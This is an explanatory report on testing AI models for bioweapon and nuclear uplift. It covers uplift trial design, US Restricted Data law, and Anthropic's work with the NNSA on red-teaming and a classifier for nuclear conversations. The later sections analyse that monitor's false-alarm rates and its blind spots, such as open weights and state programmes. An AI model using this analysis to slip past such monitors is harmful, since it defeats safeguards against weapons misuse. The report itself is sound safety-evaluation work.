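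The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a larger effect, though on a written task. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with non-experts with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). When success is common, an odds ratio overstates how much more often one group succeeds than the other. For example, if 30% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 67% of the model group succeeded, a little over twice the rate.

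Even so, the effect is clearer than any in the Active Site trial, most likely because a model can write most of a protocol itself but can't do physical lab work. Chan and colleagues cite another 2026 study with the same pattern, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them.

UK AISI has also run laboratory studies with novices. It reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers, so it is hard to know how many would have succeeded without a model. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success at cell culture, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong one. Even a clear link wouldn't prove that the model was responsible, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do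 better work.

No published laboratory trial seems to have used a model from 2026. When Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026, the Active Site trial was still the main controlled evidence on novices doing laboratory work.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and a developer wants to know whether its model raises that to 10%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

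n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. With 5% and 10%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group and 860 in total. The same formula gives these sizes for other effects:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group |
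|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 20% | about 75 |
| 30% | 60% | about 40 |

The Active Site trial was therefore about the right size to detect a rise from 5% to 20%, but it would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

On Active Site's schedule, 860 people would need about 134,000 hours of laboratory time. At the same cost per person, the trial would cost nearly $11 million, although that is probably too high because much of the cost is fixed. Recruitment would also be hard. Gupta and colleagues had to check more than 2,000 registrations by hand for their written study, which didn't require recruits to attend a laboratory for eight weeks, as this trial would.

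A ten-person developer could perhaps manage ten participants in each group before a release. With groups that small and a standard exact test, the model would have to raise the success rate from 5% to about 70% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would find "no significant difference" for almost any realistic model, and the developer might mistake that for evidence of safety. A trial this small could still show how people use the model and where it misleads them, but it can't support a claim that uplift is low.

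Easier tasks would help, because an effect is easier to detect when a fair number of people succeed. A developer could test a single step that 30% of novices can complete and look for a rise to 60%. That still takes 80 people, and success at one easy step is weaker evidence about weapons risk. The Los Alamos researchers instead recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, so that any success with one stands out. This works well if the model helps a lot. The Active Site trial unintentionally used a task close to this, but the result was uninformative because almost nobody completed it with a model either.

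### Results arrive late

One of the trial's co-authors describes running it in an essay for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to some of them. The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a model's planned release.

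The essay argues that money is less of an obstacle to laboratory trials than it seems, because good written tests are also expensive and models outgrow them quickly. One well-known set of biology questions cost an estimated $2.9 million. People who can organise a trial are scarcer than money. A small developer might find a donor for a single trial but is unlikely to have four people to spare for a year.

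METR's essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using written tests for the releases in between. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, companies can tighten the safeguards on models they have already released. The proposal explicitly covers only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. It therefore doesn't work for developers of open-weight models, who need the evidence before release.

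Open-weight developers that trail the leading companies might get around this by using trials of closed models, though with little or no time to spare. UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If researchers tested the best closed models on release, the results might be ready just before open models of similar ability appeared. But the Active Site trial took nearly eight months from its first session to publication, not counting preparation.

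### One trial for many developers

A small developer doesn't need its own trial if it can use someone else's to interpret its model's score on a written test. If novices had gained little from models that scored 40% on a test, a developer whose model scored 35% on it could reasonably expect little uplift too. The Los Alamos researchers suggest a similar approach, in which a consortium would run large trials, record exactly where models help people, and turn those moments into questions that any developer can ask a new model.

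The existing data can't show how written scores relate to laboratory success. In the Active Site trial, participants switched freely between models from three companies, so the result is a single average over many models. Researchers would have to assign different people to models of different ability. The METR essay says that adding a model is straightforward once a trial has its participants. That is true of the logistics, but each model needs enough users for a reliable result. A trial comparing four models with an internet group would need about 2,150 people to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10% with each model. Researchers could reduce this number by assuming that success rises smoothly with the written score, but that is part of what they would be trying to establish.

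The relation would also have to hold for models that weren't in the trial. It could fail if a developer trained its model on the test questions, or if a new model fixed a weakness that the questions didn't cover. In 2025, the models' mistakes with DNA sequences held novices back, and a later model that got the sequences right might help people much more without scoring much higher on a general virology test.

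Questions based on novices' problems would probably be better than questions based on experts' problems, but they may not be enough. UK AISI already has a set that imitates novices asking for help with photographs of their work. Models first outscored experts on it in mid-2025, while the people in the Active Site trial were getting little measurable benefit. Many of those people never sent a model a photograph. A written test supplies good questions that a novice may never ask. A calibrated test would have to allow for how people use models, and researchers would need to update that allowance as people become more skilled.

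Even a good calibration would be most useful to developers whose models score below those in the trial. Developers with higher-scoring models would have to extrapolate, and many written tests are too close to saturation to show how far above the trial's range a model is. The trial's uncertainty would also carry over, so if the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of success, neither could a developer relying on it. Such a calibration may be good enough for a modest model, and it's much better than a ten-person trial. A small developer with one of the strongest open models would still need new laboratory evidence.

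Developers and charities can pay for a shared trial. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded Active Site's trial, and staff from several large AI companies helped design and run it. Governments can also commission a trial of about that size. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-person randomised trial that UK AISI paid for, though it studied hacking rather than biology.

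### Borrowing a state laboratory

OpenAI has worked on biological risk with Los Alamos, which already had most of what a trial needs. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025), OpenAI said it had worked closely with the laboratory's biologists to assess whether its most advanced models could help create bioweapons. It called the collaboration successful but gave no results. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), in a statement the same day, mentioned only joint projects that had improved AI safety and assessed o1's reasoning.

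The ten-person pilot seems to be the main laboratory result from this work. It appeared more than ten months after the announcement, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5. The two organisations may have kept other results private, and for bioweapons there could be good reasons to do so, but other developers can't use those results.

For the pilot, Los Alamos supplied the volunteers, the laboratory, the ethics review and experts to supervise the work, and paid for the study from its own research funds. OpenAI provided access to the model and technical advice. A small developer could easily match OpenAI's contribution by sending the laboratory its weights before release.

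A small developer would have much less to offer in return. OpenAI's announcement was mainly about putting one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at three national laboratories to use. A government laboratory has an obvious reason to study a model that its own staff will rely on and that millions of other people already use, but little reason to spend months on one from a ten-person group unless the government makes such testing part of its job.

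## Why a private tester cannot fully test nuclear weapons knowledge

US law makes much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons secret, so a private tester without access to it often can't tell whether a model's answer is right. Even Los Alamos, which designed the first nuclear weapons, could not openly study a chatbot's help with them and publish the results, as it could for biology by using harmless bacteria.

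### The grading problem

Suppose a developer asks its model how to overcome a difficulty in designing a nuclear weapon, and the model gives a confident, detailed answer. Grading it requires knowing the correct answer, which any physicist can look up if it is in a textbook. If it is classified, a physicist without access to it can't tell whether the model has made something up or has described what weapons laboratories really do, and the two may look equally convincing. A made-up answer is mostly harmless and might even waste a bomb-maker's time, but a correct one could be a reason not to release the model.

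The usual substitutes for an answer key don't help much here. Asking the same question many times shows only whether the model is consistent, and a model can repeat a popular misconception every time. Grading by other models requires a marking scheme written by an expert, and an expert without access to the classified information can't write one. A physicist can do more by checking whether an answer obeys known physics and whether its parts are consistent with each other. Those checks should catch many wrong answers, but an answer could pass both and still be wrong about the detail that determines whether the device works.

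If a private tester can use public sources to grade only 80 of a test's 100 questions, and the model gets 60 of those right, its true score could be anywhere from 60 to 80. The 20 ungraded questions are probably the ones that matter most, since officials keep information secret when they think it would help someone build a weapon. The tester may also have asked the wrong questions, because people who have never designed a weapon don't know where designers get stuck.

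The problem is less serious for a weak model, because one that fails undergraduate nuclear physics questions is unlikely to work out what weapons laboratories know. It could still repeat a secret that leaked into its training data.

### What OpenAI tested without secrets

OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, released with the o1 model in December 2024, states that the company used no US classified information or Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design, in its tests. The card says this limited the company's ability to assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

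A senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear matters, with experience in industry and government. They studied the company's risk levels, took a 20-question quiz on those levels, and then questioned a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse requests. Of their 42 conversations, 32 ended up with a low risk rating and 10 with a medium one. Four were initially rated high, but OpenAI lowered those ratings after other experts reviewed the conversations.

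Those four disagreements are hard to interpret. The reviewers may have noticed errors that the first expert missed. But if a disagreement depended on classified information, nobody could have cited that information to settle it, even if one of the nine had learned it in a government job.

OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to stopping the spread of weapons. The other had 87 questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, and the released version of o1 scored 70% on it. The card gives no expert score for comparison, and a single author can easily miss things.

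OpenAI concluded that the released o1 could not meaningfully help with a radiological or nuclear weapon, and rated the risk low. The released version refused every prompt that experts rated medium or high. Someone who publishes a model's weights can't rely on refusals, so the ten medium-risk conversations would be the more relevant result for an open-weight model.

OpenAI has since given nuclear risk a smaller place in its safety policy. The *o3-mini System Card*, for a later OpenAI model, rated all CBRN risks together as medium, which doesn't show how nuclear risk compared with the others. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the policy, called the Preparedness Framework, and moved nuclear and radiological risk from the categories it formally tracks to its "research categories", which are for risks that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. One criterion is that OpenAI can measure the risk,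 so the grading problem may have contributed to the change, though that is a guess. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, published that August, covered biology and hacking but not nuclear weapons.

### Information that is born secret

Most American secrets become secret when an official decides that they need protection. Restricted Data works the other way round. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 make it "all data concerning" three subjects:

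- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The definition of Restricted Data excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. It doesn't mention who produced the data, or how. "Design" includes the research behind a design, and "research" includes theoretical analysis. Read literally, the definition means that a physicist with no government connections could create Restricted Data through theoretical work alone.

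Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the idea to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. All the project's information about atomic energy was secret from the start, and scientists gave little thought to what they could release until around the end of the war. Congress kept these controls in the first Atomic Energy Act, in 1946.

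The Energy Department's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR part 1045, 2018), are less sweeping than the statute. They presume that new information within the definition is classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides. The director must consider how widely known the information is, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group obtain a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from publication. The director can't classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret.

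Part 1045 also treats detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material as secret by default, and basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most information about civilian power reactors as open by default. A private tester can therefore write and grade questions about reactor physics with little legal risk.

Finding out exactly where the secret part begins is much harder. The government's detailed classification guides specify this, but agencies have to restrict the guides to people who need them, even when they contain nothing classified. The Department of Energy's *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* (2018) is a public guide to subjects that may involve Restricted Data. A developer can use it to recognize when to be careful, but not to determine whether a particular sentence is secret.

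These rules could lapse. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) was to give part 1045 a renewable expiry date, five years after July 2026, unless objections forced the department to withdraw the change. The statutory definition would remain in force even if the rules expired.

### Whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data

A model could produce nuclear secrets in at least two ways. It might repeat something from its training data, since a leak doesn't automatically declassify information. According to part 1045, the open literature may contain information that is still classified. A sufficiently capable model might also work out something secret from unclassified physics.

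The text of the law is clear on some points. The statute makes no exception for private work or machine-generated answers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, "information" means the facts themselves, whatever medium carries them, and the rules apply to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, but must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details.

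It is disputed whether private information is secret before the Secretary acts. One view is that it is already secret, because the statute covers all data and the rules presume new information to be classified. The other is that it becomes secret only when the Secretary says so in writing, because otherwise there would be little reason to reserve the decision for two officials. The rules on this power also refer to private information generated "by persons in the United States", so it is unclear how they apply to a volunteer abroad.

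It is also unclear whether a model's weights could count as classified matter, which the rules define as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. Nobody could read a secret directly from a file of numbers, but a person who runs the model and asks the right question might learn one. No court seems to have considered this.

A developer's notes on a model's answers could be more sensitive than the answers themselves. If a model proposes 50 solutions to a problem and a competent tester marks one as correct, anyone who reads the notes learns which one to trust. Part 1045 also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts because of how someone has selected or arranged them. A thorough set of nuclear questions with a checked answer key might well qualify for classification on this basis.

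A tester who suspects that an answer is secret has no easy way to find out. Anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data must first submit it to the Energy Department for review, and the section that requires this sets no deadline. Until the review, the holder must protect the material at the highest level of secrecy that might apply, but a volunteer working at home has no approved place to store it. Deciding whether to ask for a review is also difficult. A wrong answer is unlikely to endanger anyone, so the tester would need some idea of whether the answer was right, which is the same judgment that made grading it difficult.

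### The penalties

The punishment depends heavily on intent. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years for someone who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way. Under *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring the data with that intent can also lead to a life sentence.

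A developer that publishes a model in good faith has no such intent. It is harder to say what would give it reason to believe that someone will misuse the data. If a tester warned that the model seemed to know something dangerous, and the developer published the weights anyway, a prosecutor could use the warning as evidence. A developer that had never tested its model might be in a stronger legal position, which unfortunately could discourage testing. Prosecutors do not appear to have brought such a case over a language model.

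Government employees and contractors, including former ones, face a separate fine of up to $12,500 for knowingly giving Restricted Data to someone not authorised to receive it. The U.S. Code applies the same fine to anyone who conspires to communicate or receive the data. A developer therefore can't solve the grading problem by hiring a retired weapons designer to mark its model's answers.

In a similar situation, Part 1045 prohibits people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of apparently secret information they see in the open literature, because a comment could do more damage than the original publication. Staying silent about some answers wouldn't work in a test either. If the designer corrected the wrong answers and declined to discuss the others, the developer would soon learn which ones were right.

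### The *Progressive* case

The best-known test of this law against a private speaker came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. In briefs quoted by a columnist in the New York Law Journal, the government argued that Restricted Data in the article would still be secret even if it was Morland's original work.

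In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) writes that he temporarily blocked the article on 9 March. He also records the government's broader claim that it could restrain publication even of facts from public sources once a writer had combined them in a sufficiently dangerous way. If courts accepted that claim, it could cover much of what a language model does.

Scientists disputed how secret the material was. In statements reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they said the basic idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could derive it from public documents and ordinary physics.

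Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 28 March, which kept the article out of print while the case continued. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes his reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but a mistaken ruling in its favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He found that the government had met its burden under the section of the Act on communicating Restricted Data.

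The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* explains that the government gave up after other newspapers published the information. The magazine printed the article in November 1979.

No higher court decided whether the injunction was lawful, so the case established only that one judge was willing to apply the Act to a private writer, in a preliminary ruling that doesn't bind other courts. Lawyers can still reasonably disagree about whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private person's own work as born secret, and a small developer can't afford six months in court to get an answer.

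The episode also shows how enforcement can fail. The injunction became useless once other people had published the material, and the government would face the same problem with open weights almost as soon as they were online.

### Why a volunteer project can't get clearance

A developer could avoid much of this trouble with lawful access to the classified information, but the government must first approve both the people who will see it and the place where they will work.

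A person needs a security clearance to see classified information about nuclear weapons design, which US law calls Restricted Data. Getting a clearance requires a background investigation. It also requires sponsorship by a government agency, or by a contractor that already does classified work, for a job that needs the information, so people can't apply on their own. Access to Restricted Data is generally limited to US citizens. Clearance holders can see only what their work requires, so a volunteer who has a clearance through a job at a weapons laboratory can't use it to help a hobby project.

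An organisation needs a facility clearance, which also requires a sponsor. The government examines who owns and controls the organisation, clears its senior managers and checks that it can protect classified material. To test a model against nuclear secrets, the organisation would also need approved computers to run it on and secure storage for the results. The Energy Department issues permits for private access to some Restricted Data, but these are for civilian uses of atomic energy.

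A start-up with American founders could conceivably get all this if an agency wanted its help, but probably not in the few weeks before a release. OpenAI already had researchers with security clearances by January 2025, when it announced its work with the national laboratories.

A volunteer project with members in Brazil, Germany and India has almost no chance of getting security clearance. It may not be a legal entity, in which case there is no organization to clear. Most of its members would be ineligible as individuals, and any who were eligible would have to keep the detailed results from the others. A project that works in public could at most receive a short verdict from someone inside the government.

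Moving the project to Britain would not free it from the US rules. US officials can move information about many foreign nuclear programmes into a less tightly controlled category, but the Code of Federal Regulations excludes Restricted Data on British and Canadian programmes from that category. British weapons information in American hands can therefore remain Restricted Data.

### The contrast with biology

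Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information, and its 1954 successor as the only other one. Part 1045 presumes that basic biology and medicine are unclassified. The government classifies some work on biological threats, but it has to decide to do so, so a university virologist's dangerous discovery is not automatically classified.

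Most of the knowledge needed for a biological test is therefore open, although there may be few experts who have it. An outside expert willing to help can usually do so lawfully, and other experts can check the answer key, as they did for SecureBio's virology test.

This makes biology easier to test, but hardly safer. If the dangerous knowledge is mostly public, models can learn it and attackers can find it without a model. Someone building a nuclear weapon also has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply.

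### The Nth Country Experiment

The grading problem matters less if secrecy protects little. Physicists have doubted the value of secrecy since the beginning. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a manuscript that nine young physicists wrote just after the war to show that scientific secrecy was futile. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory ran a practical test of how much secrecy protects.

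The laboratory, at Livermore in California, wanted to know how easily another country could design a bomb. "Nth country" meant whichever country tried next. Between 1964 and 1967, the laboratory employed three physicists on the project, with no more than two at a time for much of it. They had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They had to design a nuclear explosive using only the open literature. By later accounts, they could also describe an experiment they wanted to run, and people who knew about weapons would tell them roughly what would happen.

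They finished after about three person-years of work. The government later released the laboratory's summary with much of the text blacked out, but the rest indicates that the laboratory's weapons experts considered the design credible.

This experiment was close to what researchers would now call an uplift test, with a library in place of a language model. It had no comparison group, and the participants knew a great deal of physics and were novices only in weapons. They could check their own calculations, but only people with classified knowledge could say whether the design was likely to work. A private company that repeated the experiment today couldn't grade the resulting design and might not be allowed to keep it.

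The result suggests that secrecy offers limited protection for a basic design against trained physicists with enough time. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small team that had help with its hypothetical experiments, and nobody built the device. Secrecy may also protect advanced designs and methods of producing material much better than it protects a basic design. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that its model is safe just because the training data contained no secrets, since the Livermore physicists had no secrets to work from either.

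A model could provide uplift by letting trained physicists finish nuclear weapons work in weeks, or by letting people with much less training do the same work. A correct answer doesn't by itself show either kind of uplift, since a good physicist might have found it without the model. Judging uplift takes someone who knows both the answer and how hard it is to reach. In the United States, most such people work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, or for its laboratories. The NNSA has tested Anthropic's Claude models itself.

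## How the US nuclear agency tested Claude and shared a list of warning signs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on a government agency, the NNSA, to evaluate them for nuclear and radiological risk. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists ten evaluations for biological risk but says that it runs none of its own for these two risks. Anthropic has far more money and staff than a small developer, so its arrangement with the NNSA is probably close to the best that a private company can get.

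### Running Claude in a Top Secret environment

The system card dates the formal partnership to February 2024, but Anthropic's August 2025 announcement says it began in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published in November 2024, says the red-teaming began that April. The two sides may have signed an agreement in February and started testing two months later.

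The NNSA's staff began by testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a computing environment approved for Top Secret information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The company prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

This arrangement largely solves the grading problem. Inside a secure system, officials can ask secret questions, compare the answers with what weapons laboratories know, and store their notes lawfully. Anthropic only has to supply the model, and its engineers don't need to see a classified answer key.

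The drawback is that Anthropic learns little from the tests. According to the system card, the NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. In 2024 the company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. It may have done so privately, but the public still doesn't know how many questions the NNSA asked or how well Claude answered them. The NNSA later helped build a safeguard, which might mean that its staff found something worrying, but they could equally have wanted a precaution for later models.

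The testing was also slow. The pilot ran until February 2025, long enough for the NNSA to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had introduced in June 2024. Such a delay would be a serious problem for an open-weight developer, which needs results before release.

### Turning the list into a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began working on safeguards. The NNSA gave the company a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to receive it.

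The NNSA could share these indicators because noticing that a user seems to be working on a weapon is easier than grading Claude's answers. The indicators describe what such work looks like from the outside, so Anthropic can look for dangerous conversations without learning how a weapon works, much as a bank can flag a suspicious payment without knowing what the money is for. Anthropic can't use them to judge whether Claude's answers are correct or how much uplift they would give.

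Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign while they are happening. Anthropic compares it to a spam filter.

The NNSA couldn't share its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to give its users' conversations to a national security agency, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. The NNSA provided some examples, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

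An official could correct a label without explaining why, so Anthropic benefited from the official's judgement without learning the classified facts behind it.

The test was not very independent, though. Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's indicators and generated the prompts from the NNSA's examples, and the NNSA then checked the labels. A good score shows that the classifier reproduces the agency's idea of a concerning conversation, at least for conversations that resemble its examples, but not that people in a real weapons programme would ask similar questions. The score could also be inflated if Anthropic calculated its final figures on prompts it had already used to improve the classifier. The company hasn't made clear whether it did, but it describes the results as preliminary.

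### What the August 2025 figures show

When Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, it reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* initially described the 5.2% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed as benign conversations labelled harmful. Axios later corrected the article to say that they were harmful conversations labelled benign.

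The three figures together reveal roughly what the test set contained. With no false alarms, every error was a missed concerning prompt. If *f* is the fraction of prompts that were concerning, then

0.052 × *f* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

which gives *f* ≈ 0.73. About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. A program that labelled every prompt "concerning" would have been right 73% of the time, so that is the baseline for judging the 96.2%.

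In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones. The estimated detection rate is fairly reliable for prompts of this kind, with a 95% interval from about 91% to 97%.

The result on false alarms is much weaker because it rests on only about 81 prompts. If the false-alarm rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 81 independent benign prompts is (1 − *r*)⁸¹. That chance is 5% when *r* is 3.6%, so the test can't rule out a rate of about 3.6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

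Even a 1% rate would cause trouble, because hardly any real conversations are concerning. Suppose that a company's users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are concerning. This number is invented, but the true proportion is probably small. At the measured detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The number of false alarms would depend on the rate that the test couldn't pin down:

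| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Concerning conversations caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 95 | 0.3% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, reviewers would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find one that mattered. All four rates in the table are consistent with the published test. To show with similar confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

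Benign prompts are easy to write, so a larger test would not have been hard. It would be even easier to measure the share of nuclear conversations that the classifier flags in live use. When concerning conversations are very rare, that share is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, because nearly all flags are false alarms. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published it.

### What happened in live use

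By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well, but that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones.

The classifier raised false alarms after events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations in which people were only discussing those events. The company had taken the test result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but conversations about the news were evidently harder to classify than the benign prompts in the test. False alarms of this kind also arrive together, because many people ask about the same event in the same week, and they could overwhelm a small team.

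Anthropic handled these false alarms with a second tool that summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, the tool correctly classified the discussions as harmless. A second stage like this can make a high false-alarm rate manageable. If it cleared 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the example above, only 100 would remain, about as many as the genuine cases. However, it must not clear the genuine cases too, and Anthropic has published no figures on how often it does.

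The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were using deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know it was running. This shows that it worked in the live system. But red-teamers pretending to want a weapon may write prompts much like the synthetic ones, and Anthropic gave no example of the classifier catching a real attempt at misuse. Anthropic would also have no easy way to count the attempts the classifier missed, since nobody has a reason to look at unflagged conversations.

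### Whether it guards against a real danger

There are good reasons to doubt that the classifier prevents much harm. The basic science of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old and much of it is public, and the Livermore experiment suggests that trained physicists can use it to make substantial progress toward a design. For a non-state group, obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium is probably a bigger obstacle than the design. If Claude never learned any secrets in training, filtering its conversations may block little information that isn't already available in a good library.

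Outsiders can't draw a firm conclusion from the red-teaming. If the NNSA's experts failed to get anything dangerous out of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model may have known too little, and the result wouldn't show whether a stronger successor would be dangerous.

In 2024, Anthropic and the NNSA both explained why they considered the work worthwhile. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios that the federal government has "unique expertise" for evaluating certain national security risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called it a national security imperative to test whether AI could generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. In the 2025 announcement, Anthropic added that conversations about nuclear weapons are rare but high-stakes. These are reasons to examine the risk, but they don't address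 the point about material.

A better reply is that producing plutonium or enriched uranium also takes a great deal of knowledge, so a model could help a weapons programme produce material as well as design a weapon. This matters most for states. Anthropic's higher threshold for CBRN risk covers models that could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs", some of which might obtain material but lack experience. The company judges that Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't cross this threshold, though it is less certain than it would like to be. One reason it gives is that restricted access to information limits its understanding of possible attackers and the capabilities they would need.

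A state weapons programme has good reason not to discuss its problems with an American company's chatbot, because the company watches for such conversations. It would be more likely to run an open-weight model on its own computers. The classifier therefore offers the least protection against the users who could probably do the most with a model's help. It is more useful against amateurs, but a lack of nuclear material would probably stop them anyway.

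The classifier seems worth having because it costs little to run and might catch someone careless. The red-teaming is probably the more valuable part of the partnership because the NNSA, unlike a private tester, could notice if a future model started giving correct answers to questions about classified information.

### The 2026 dispute

The partnership depends on good relations between the company and the government, which broke down in February 2026. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused to drop this condition, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD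 clash* reports that agencies already using it had six months to phase it out.

The order covered the whole government, although the dispute had nothing to do with nuclear safety testing. In March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that the dispute was still disrupting the National Security Agency, a separate signals intelligence body. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether the NNSA has continued to test Claude.

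Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the government. But if the testing has stopped, the company has no equally good way to find out whether a newer model contains information that the older ones didn't, or whether the list needs new indicators.

Anthropic has also been hiring its own specialists. Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, a Romanian account of a BBC report from March 2026, describes an advertisement for someone with knowledge of dirty bombs and at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. OpenAI was offering up to $455,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, almost twice what Anthropic offered. In July, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also recruiting analysts to work on nuclear harm.

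Few small developers could match those salaries, and even Anthropic can't hire its way round the secrecy rules on nuclear weapons design.

### What a small developer could use

A small developer would first have to get the list. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum and make its resources available to other leading AI companies. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Forum has since set up a programme on nuclear risk, described in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. The programme will publish material only after domain experts have reviewed it. No other company seems to have said publicly that it has received the list or built a similar classifier.

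A ten-person group is unlikely to get a similar partnership soon. The offer was to leading companies. Under the announced plan, developers would adopt the approach in partnership with the NNSA, which has little reason to spend time on a small model. Anthropic's staff could read the list, but that doesn't mean they can share it freely.

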